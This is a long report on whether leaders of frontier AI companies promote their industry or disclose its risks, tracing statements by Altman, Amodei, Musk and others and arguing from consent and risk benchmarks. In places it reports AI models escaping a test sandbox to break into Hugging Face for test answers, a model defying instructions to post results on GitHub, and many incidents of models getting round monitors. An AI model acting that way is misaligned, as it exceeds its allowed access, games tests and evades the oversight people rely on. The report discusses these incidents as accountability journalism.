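# Should the heads of leading AI companies promote their industry or disclose its risks?

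## What are the two roles, and why does one person hold both?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as "agents", programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best-known companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their chief executives raise money, decide with their boards what to train and when to release it, and speak for the company to customers, shareholders, legislators and the press. They also receive the results of safety tests that few people outside the company see. The same person therefore has a business to promote and private knowledge of its dangers, and people disagree about which should determine what that person says in public.

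Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Elon Musk runs xAI. At Google, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis led the lab until August 2026, when he became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs it day to day and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, and China's DeepSeek and Moonshot among the other companies in the field.

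### What the companies know and outsiders do not

Most of the private knowledge concerns models that the public has never used. A company tests a new model, and often uses it for its own research, well before selling it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public product's guardrails (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*). Even an outsider who uses the public version every day is therefore studying a weaker and better-behaved system than the one the chief executive hears about.

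In September, Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got round monitors or guardrails. Most of the results were not public, and none of the incidents was known to have caused tangible harm. California requires the largest developers to report on the risks of their internal models, but they file those reports privately and can write more or less what they like. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, told Transformer that "there's no way to know from the outside" what the filings contain.

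A chief executive's knowledge also has limits. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. So when a leader doesn't mention a danger, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the leader is hiding it or hasn't grasped what the researchers have found.

### One fact, told in two ways

An industry advocate is a leader who uses the position to win customers, capital, public goodwill and favourable rules for the industry. A risk discloser is a leader who tells outsiders what the company knows or believes about the dangers of its technology, even when this harms the company. Both may hold the same beliefs, and neither has to lie. When deciding what to share, the advocate considers how a fact could affect demand and the industry's standing and passes on the part that helps, while the discloser considers who would act differently if they knew it and makes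 sure those people hear it.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 1 October. On 1 September, its testers find that the model can break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. The chief executive must address four audiences that month.

| Audience | What the advocate would say | What the discloser would say |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | This is the best security tool the company has built, and it arrives in October. | The model can attack systems as well as defend them. The launch may slip, and some functions will stay locked. |
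| Investors | Security work opens a large new market. | The finding may delay revenue and raise costs, and the company could face claims if someone misuses the model. |
| Regulators | The company's own procedures caught this, which shows that new rules are unnecessary. | Here are the test, the result and what the testers still do not know. Officials should run their own tests before October. |
| The public | AI will soon find and repair flaws in the software everyone depends on. | The company has built something that can break that software, and has not yet shown that it can control it. |

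Everything in the advocate's column could be true, and a security firm would want such a model. But the column doesn't warn a hospital that runs old software about what may be coming, and the hospital is the one that needs the month's notice. The discloser doesn't have to publish everything. Describing how the model breaks in would help attackers, so a careful discloser reports that it can break in but withholds the method.

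OpenAI went through something close to this in the summer of 2026 with a model named Astra. Lebanon24's *Astra يربك OpenAI.. قدرات سيبرانية خطيرة تؤخر الإطلاق* reports that on 1 August the company published 249 pages of results in which Astra solved ten mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade. Six days later OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber capability, which means finding unknown security flaws and turning them into working attacks without human help. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) quotes a post from the same day in which Altman both promoted the model and disclosed its risk. He called Astra powerful and said OpenAI was working to make it generally available, but that its cyber abilities meant the company needed a little longer to do this safely, "but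 hopefully not too long". Lebanon24 also reported that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about its plan to delay the release.

By 1 September OpenAI had dropped the hedge and stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. It said a small group of testers would get the advanced security functions first, and ordinary users should expect safety checks that sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious link to security. The same announcement reports Astra's perfect score on a test of writing attacks and calls the model OpenAI's "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that best keeps to what its developers intend. The announcement could therefore appeal to both buyers of security software and worried officials.

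### Forecasts, findings, incidents and requests

Disputes about whether a leader is honest about risk often run together statements that call for quite different checks.

In September 2026, amid a run of warnings from the industry, Amodei forecast that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) gives the background. Nobody can verify a forecast when it is made. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, puts the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10 to 20 per cent but calls such estimates a "wild guess" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026).

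A finding is a claim about one model, such as that Astra meets the critical threshold. Anyone with access to the model and the test can check the finding by repeating the test, but the company controls that access.

When a company reports an incident, others can confirm or dispute its account, because the event has already happened and left logs and victims. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skill and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the test's answers. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

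Amodei asks the industry to slow down. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, asks governments to rely on the laws they already have. Policy requests like these can't be true or false, so what matters is what each policy would do and for whom.

A leader can be candid in one of these and silent in another. In May 2026 OpenAI celebrated the mathematical work of an unreleased model. That model had also ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Transformer worked out that OpenAI disclosed the episode at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after an announcement about the mathematics that did not mention the misbehaviour. To its credit, the company had taken the model out of use until it improved the safeguards, which no law required.

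Critics of the warnings mix the categories as well. When Huang said "Enough predictions" on Ezra Klein's podcast, he was objecting to forecasts, and Hinton more or less agrees with him about the precision of the numbers. The objection does not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which is not a prediction. Huang has also made a forecast himself, and a more confident one than Hinton's. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang said there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030.

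### Whose interests count

Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors and officers to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders. They must inform themselves before they decide and put the company's interest ahead of their own. The duty leaves wide room for judgment and does not oblige anyone to talk up a product. A chief executive who postpones the imaginary October launch because a break-in by the model could ruin the company is, on any ordinary reading, serving the shareholders. The duty is harder to apply when the danger would fall almost entirely on other people and the company would keep earning.

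Catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or the loss of human control over AI. ABC7 describes two broad groups of scenarios. In one, an AI improves itself until it controls people. In the other, people use AI to do enormous damage, for example by creating and spreading a disease that kills most of the world's population. Experts do not know how likely either is. The Hugging Face break-in was far smaller in scale, but it worries researchers because a far more capable model might behave the same way with far more at stake.

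Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that that break-in was like a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were not even passengers. The comparison shows how the two terms differ. The people on the ground hold no shares, so a duty to the company and its shareholders does not extend to them.

### When a warning pays and when it costs

Sometimes the same statement serves both roles. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is dangerous if attackers use it and valuable if defenders do, so a warning about the danger also advertises the model's ability. Candour can also please investors. One Anthropic investor found the company's warnings credible and wondered who else in the industry would be willing or able to speak so frankly, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). A leader who gives a profitable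 warning may not be giving it for the profit, but the warning alone is poor evidence of which role the leader is playing.

Other warnings cost the companies money. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. It said tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and monitoring added about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covered. Altman explained the pause in a public post the same day, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities got ahead of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reproduced the post. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed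 Mills to delays in training a recent model, and said the company might hold back even when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to curb his warnings, Axios reported, citing The Information. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh writes that the leaders themselves face a difficulty because they call the race dangerous while trying to win it, and that at some point a warning has to change what the company does.

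Google has moved slightly toward giving the two jobs to different people. Pichai told staff that Hassabis had been spending much of his time "engaging externally", and that the new post would let him focus fully on shaping the future of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human thinking in all areas (ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* quotes the memo). A chairman with no product deadlines may find it easier to talk about danger, but in time he may know less about the latest test results. Hassabis also remains Alphabet's chief scientist, so he is still part of the business. At OpenAI and Anthropic the chief executive still does both jobs. A practical reason is that the person who can delay a launch needs to know why it should wait, and customers, investors and officials all want to hear from the person who decides.

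### Why a chip supplier is in the argument

Huang's company, Nvidia, makes the chips that train and run many of the most powerful AI models, though the unreleased models at issue are not its own. *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, in Financial Express, treated his remarks as significant for this reason. Slower AI development could mean fewer orders for Nvidia. Nvidia is also the most valuable company in the world, and Huang has influence with President Donald Trump. Trump telephoned him in the middle of a presentation to call AI doom "a hoax", according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*.

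Huang calls the other leaders' warnings "irresponsible" and suspects "ulterior reasons". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* quotes him as saying of chief executives who ask governments for more regulation that "obviously they're advocating for themselves". His own motives can be questioned on the same grounds. Nvidia and Anthropic clashed in 2025 over American limits on chip exports to China, with Anthropic in favour of tighter controls. But Nvidia could also profit from concern about AI's risks. As Hong observed, money spent on defences against rogue agents would also buy chips. In September 2026 Nvidia launched a platform for controlling agents and promoted it by claiming it could have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which another company had disclosed.

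None of this shows that Huang is wrong. He calls safety "paramount" and wants companies to assign engineers to it rather than frighten people. His opinion on forecasts may be as good as anyone's, but he is less well placed to contradict a finding about a model that another company has built, tested and kept private.

The rest of this report covers what the leaders of AI companies have said about the danger and whether that has changed as their businesses grew. It also considers why they might owe the public candour, what the honest case for promotion is, and whether their warnings work as advertising. The answer depends partly on the law, including what a company such as Anthropic must put in a prospectus before it sells shares and what any developer must report after something goes wrong. It also depends on who can dismiss a chief executive, and on whether a company's lobbyists ask for the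 same things its leaders call for in speeches. Leaders of older industries have faced the same choice, and we can now examine the results. Even a sincere leader has to give outsiders some reason to believe what they say.

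## What have the leaders said about the danger?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not. Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang did not sign either.

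A leader's failure to sign a statement is weak evidence of what he believed. Musk did not sign the May statement, but two months earlier he had signed a more demanding open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, which asked companies to stop training anything stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign that letter. The May statement was easier to sign because it gave no probability or date and did not ask the signatories' companies to do anything.

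### Dario Amodei

Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI before he worked in the field. In October 2013, while still a biologist, he joined a strategy conversation with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit that had warned about superhuman AI for years and later published a record of the talk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalled that he joined the field in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. He also described a "haunting question" from that time, whether to work on AI at all.

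He gave his best-known estimate on Logan Bartlett's podcast in October 2023, when he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. At an Axios event in September 2025, he said 25 per cent.

Between those two dates he wrote mainly about benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, he argued that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He said he had mostly talked about risks until then partly because AI companies that dwell on the benefits "can come off like propagandists".

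*The Adolescence of Technology*, the companion essay on risk, came out on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear. The newcomers might have hostile goals. Terrorists might use them, or a government or company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they could put much of the workforce out of a job, and the speed of change could destabilise society in ways nobody had planned for.

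In the same essay he rejected the claim that AI will inevitably turn on humanity, and even the claim that general reasoning shows it probably will. He called humanity's odds of getting through the danger "good", warned against "doomerism", and wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence.

Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here" and that laws requiring companies to publish their safety procedures and test results were no longer enough. His main example was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding security flaws had alarmed banks and governments. He proposed regulating the most powerful models like aircraft. Outside testers would examine each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three.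 The government could block any model that failed.

The next step came on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", which led him to the forecast about a swarm taking over the internet. The plan has three steps:

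1. Each frontier AI company admits embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
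3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also defended not signing the 2023 letter, writing that a pause made "little sense" then because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the day. He was less accommodating toward China than the third step might suggest. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States.

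Amodei gave two television interviews that weekend. On CNN, Anderson Cooper asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports that he would no longer give a single probability. He said a figure such as 10 per cent makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depends on what companies and governments choose to do. He called the chance of disaster "very low" on the right path but said it could be higher than 10 per cent on the wrong one. Overall, he thought there was "some chance", though "not all that high".

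That is a reasonable point about probability, but the public learns less from it than from the old estimate. Amodei gives two conditional chances, neither with a number, so people also need to know which path he thinks the industry is on. His colleague Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was still willing to give a figure. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, as International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reported.

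Amodei made his harshest remark about his own industry in the other interview, broadcast on 13 September. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied to people" about the technology's risks. Infobae's Spanish-language account, *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026), reports that he also said the industry had wanted to present AI as positively as possible, and that too much of it had done so, though Anthropic never had. In that account he names no company and gives no example, so readers cannot check the accusation against a particular statement. He also told the interviewer that nobody needed to panic that day, and that Anthropic would keep releasing more advanced models after testing each one exhaustively.

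Amodei published Part 2 of the essay on 30 November, the same day he announced a delay to Anthropic's next large training run. He outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

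### Sam Altman

Altman's early statements were at least as stark as Amodei's. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That year he also joked that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Afifi-Sabet (2026) was still discussing the line eleven years later in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*. In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us".

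Altman was more guarded before the US Senate on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him the 2015 sentence and suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" only after another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named it. He still made a bold policy request, for a new agency that would license the most capable models and withdraw the licence from any company that broke the rules. Six days later he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would probably require something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A week after that he signed the extinction statement.

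Altman's emphasis had changed when he returned to a Senate committee two years later, in May 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval would be to America's chances in the AI race, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, and someone can favour licensing while opposing a clumsy version of it, but Altman did not repeat his own proposal. The next month he wrote in an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that humanity was close to building superintelligence and that the change had so far been less strange than one might expect. He still listed making AI reliably do what people want as the first problem to solve, but he gave the danger much less space than the benefits.

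Altman's tone became firmer again in 2026, some months before Amodei called for a slowdown. In Delhi on 19 February, he asked for immediate safeguards and revived the idea of a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also predicted that by 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. In July he proposed a US-led forum to set standards and assess risks. It would supply AI to the countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes from his article in the Financial Times. Altman also had a commercial interest in the plan, since the AI would presumably come from American companies such as his own.

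In September, Altman spoke about the danger to several audiences within two weeks. When Amodei's essay appeared, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators. In a post quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026), he named two ways AI could go very badly. People could lose control of it, or one person, company or country could use it to impose a worldview on everyone else.

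Altman then said at Dreamforce, the business software company Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco, "I think the world is right to be afraid of this." News outlets disagreed about what "this" was. LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists* linked the remark to his comment that people now find it easier to imagine how AI could go wrong. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026) placed it straight after he spoke of a "real fear" that some AI companies could gain too much power over the economy. If TechRadar has the order right, he was endorsing a fear of companies like OpenAI, which is narrower than the headlines suggested and more awkward for him. He went on to say, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing." LBC adds that he expected companies to "slow down or stop" if safety did not stay ahead of capability.

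Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. He said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his argument more fully. He said the risk was too high whether people put it at 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and that nobody should train a model without a very strong case that people can control it. He told the council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, and that competition was no excuse for hasty decisions. He also asked for shared ways of measuring what models can do and fast international reporting of incidents. He said governments had to shape the most important choices, which "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Hürriyet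 Daily News, 2026, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*).

Taken literally, the standard on catastrophic risk would require a company to show that the chance of catastrophe from its next model was below one in a thousand, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that chance. The rule about training is easier to apply, because an outsider could at least ask to see the company's argument that it can control the model.

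On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the more concrete proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The proposal went further than Altman's 2023 Senate testimony, in which he asked that building powerful systems require a licence but did not propose a ceiling on their power.

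### Hassabis, Musk, Zuckerberg and Nadella

Hassabis has changed his language least. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world should take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had no figure for the chance of catastrophe, but that it was "definitely non-zero". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) both report that he supported Amodei's September essay, though neither quotes him. By then he no longer ran Google DeepMind, so his support did not commit the company to anything.

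Musk gave the earliest of the famous warnings, and his actions have been the hardest to predict from what he said. In October 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after the letter calling for others to pause. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 or 20 per cent. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it was not he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

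He replied to Amodei's essay with "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this backed the argument without endorsing any particular policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Amodei had asked for something different. A rule that only delayed public release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

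Zuckerberg has been the most consistent sceptic. In 2017 he called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible, obviously referring to Musk. His position softened slightly in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would be careful about which models it let anyone download. In September 2026 he argued that companies already have the responsibility and the incentive to make their systems safe. Outlook India's *‘Right To Be Afraid’* counts the leaders of Meta and Nvidia among the opponents of a coordinated slowdown.

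Nadella has mostly discussed dangers more ordinary than catastrophe. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the law would limit what companies could deploy, because a person must answer for what an AI does. In Davos in January 2026 he warned about the industry's public standing, saying it would lose its "social permission" to use scarce energy unless AI visibly improved health, education and business.

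### Who changed, and in front of whom

| Leader | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Signs the extinction statement; 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe | Long essay on benefits; 25 per cent | Asks for binding rules in June and a slower pace in September; stops giving one number |
| Altman | Signs; asks the Senate for licensing | Calls heavy-handed prior approval "disastrous" | Returns to safeguards in February; says in September that no catastrophic risk is acceptable; proposes limits in November |
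| Hassabis | Signs; compares AI with climate change | Risk "definitely non-zero" | Backs Amodei's September essay |
| Musk | Signs the pause letter; announces xAI | 10 or 20 per cent; later "most likely" good | "Dario is right", but research unlikely to slow |
| Zuckerberg | Signs neither document | Acknowledges "novel safety concerns" | Says companies have reason enough to be safe |
| Nadella | Signs neither document | Says a person must answer for what AI does | Warns of losing "social permission" |

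Altman's tone has changed the most. The largest change was between two Senate committee hearings, so a difference in audience can't explain it. Between the hearings, OpenAI grew enormously and Washington's priority shifted from regulating AI to competing with China. The transcripts alone can't show which of these affected his tone, or whether he had become less worried.

Amodei's estimate of the danger stayed in much the same range for years, but his requests to governments became steadily more demanding: publication of test results in 2025, power to block a release in June 2026, and limits on the speed of progress by September. He says this is because the models became more dangerous. The dates fit that explanation, since he called for binding rules after Mythos Preview and for pacing after the Hugging Face break-in.

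Differences between audiences are easiest to see in September 2026, when both men spoke so often that they had little time to change their minds between speeches. At Dreamforce, Altman told companies that buy AI that he was "very confident" the industry could proceed safely, and he urged businesses to adopt AI tools. The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* quotes him telling the Security Council about eight days later that AI "calls for extreme care". But he also spoke of danger to the software buyers, calling the Hugging Face break-in "obviously a terrifying incident", and of progress to the diplomats, telling them that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

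Amodei told the same council by video that AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Ten days earlier, he had told television viewers that the chance of things going wrong was not all that high. The statements are compatible, since a modest chance of a huge disaster is still a grave risk, but each would leave a different impression on someone who heard only that one. His essays mix warning and reassurance more evenly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei always feels obliged to open with AI's great potential, and that he asserts the happy outcome without arguing for it.

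Coxon wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but had told him privately that they were afraid. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could have heard such things, but he named nobody. If he is right, these people are more worried than their public statements suggest.

Bengio, speaking at the same Security Council meeting, disputed a premise of many of the leaders' statements, that competition leaves them little choice. He said the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of choices "made by the companies themselves".

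## Why might they owe the public a candid account of the risks?

Even if Coxon is right about what executives admit in private, their silence wrongs the public only if they owe it their real opinion. Amodei thinks AI companies do. In a May interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that producers of the technology "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He was talking about jobs rather than catastrophe. He thought AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and that most of the people affected were unaware of the risk.

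That November, on CBS's *60 Minutes*, he extended the idea to AI's dangers in general. He said that AI companies that didn't discuss these dangers could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but didn't talk about them or prevent them. Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026) recounts that tobacco executives told Congress in 1994 that they did not think cigarettes were addictive, decades after their industry knew they were.

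Neither remark explains where the duty comes from. Four arguments could support it, and they call for somewhat different disclosures.

### Dangers that other people did not choose

One argument starts from consent:

1. AI companies expose the public to a chance of catastrophe.
2. The public did not choose this exposure and cannot opt out of it.
3. People have a right to know about a serious danger that someone else imposes on them without their choice.
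4. The leaders of AI companies should therefore tell the public what they know about the danger.

The right to know is familiar from medical research. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential to any experiment on a person. It also required that subjects understand what they are agreeing to and be free to stop if they feel unable to continue. Amodei has called AI development "an experiment", and Anthropic is trying to put guardrails on it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

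But the medical standard requires much more than candour. A patient can refuse to join a trial or leave halfway through. Someone who learns that an AI company may be endangering the world can't opt out of the danger, so being told about it doesn't amount to consent. The information still lets people prepare, object, or vote for someone who will object for them.

The right to know can't cover every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day without notifying them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing people to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road travel roughly meets that test, because most pedestrians also travel by car or bus and everyone knows that cars can kill.

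*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) supports the premise that the danger from AI falls largely on people who do not control it. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The 272 specialists rated AI users and the wider public "highly" or "extremely" vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to governments and developers of general-purpose models. However, they were rating responsibility for reducing the risks, and a company could in principle reduce a risk without disclosing it.

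### A 10 per cent risk beside a nuclear plant

How much a leader must disclose depends partly on how large the danger is. A chief executive might believe there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. The Delphi panel gave at least that probability to 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

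A 10 per cent risk over five years, spread evenly, is about 2.1 per cent a year, because a 97.9 per cent chance of getting through each year gives a 90 per cent chance of getting through all five. The table compares that annual figure with benchmarks from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

| Benchmark | Highest annual chance | How many times higher is 2.1 per cent? |
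|---|---|---|
| US: severe damage to one reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | About 210 |
| US: a large release of radiation from one reactor | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 21,000 |
| The same release from any of 100 reactors | 1 in 10,000 | About 210 |
| Britain: one industrial accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 | About 100 |

The row for 100 reactors, roughly the size of the American fleet, is a fairer comparison than the row above it because the AI estimate covers a whole industry. Adjusting the core-damage benchmark in the same way would lower the ratio to about two. But core damage can occur without killing anyone, while the AI estimate includes outcomes with a million deaths.

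The risk exceeds the British limit even over a longer period. Amodei's old estimate of 10 to 25 per cent had no time frame, but even 10 per cent spread over a century is about 1 in 950 a year, five times the limit. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk governance frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of core damage by using records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail and working out which combinations of failures would cause it. They use judgement too, but others can check each part of the estimate. Nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe, so the 10 per cent figure measures how strongly someone believes one will happen. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher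 probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried.

Risk estimates also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. The Fukushima accident of 2011 would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study because it cost well over $100 billion, although radiation killed very few people, if any. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

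The comparison therefore can't show that AI is 200 times as dangerous as America's reactors. But it does show that a leader who sincerely believes the 10 per cent figure thinks his industry is imposing a risk that regulators in other industries would refuse to license, so he can't also claim that the risk is too small to mention.

He would have to doubt his estimate almost completely before its uncertainty became a reason not to announce it. Suppose he gives it only one chance in a hundred of being right and assumes there is otherwise no danger. The risk is still 0.1 per cent over five years, or about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is Britain's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. Lesser doubts are a reason to publish the range, the reasoning and what would change his mind.

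In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wanted stronger evidence before stricter rules, which is reasonable for a law that binds everyone. But companies shouldn't wait for stronger evidence before disclosing risks, because they hold much of the evidence themselves, and people can't be persuaded by evidence they haven't seen.

### Knowing what nobody else knows

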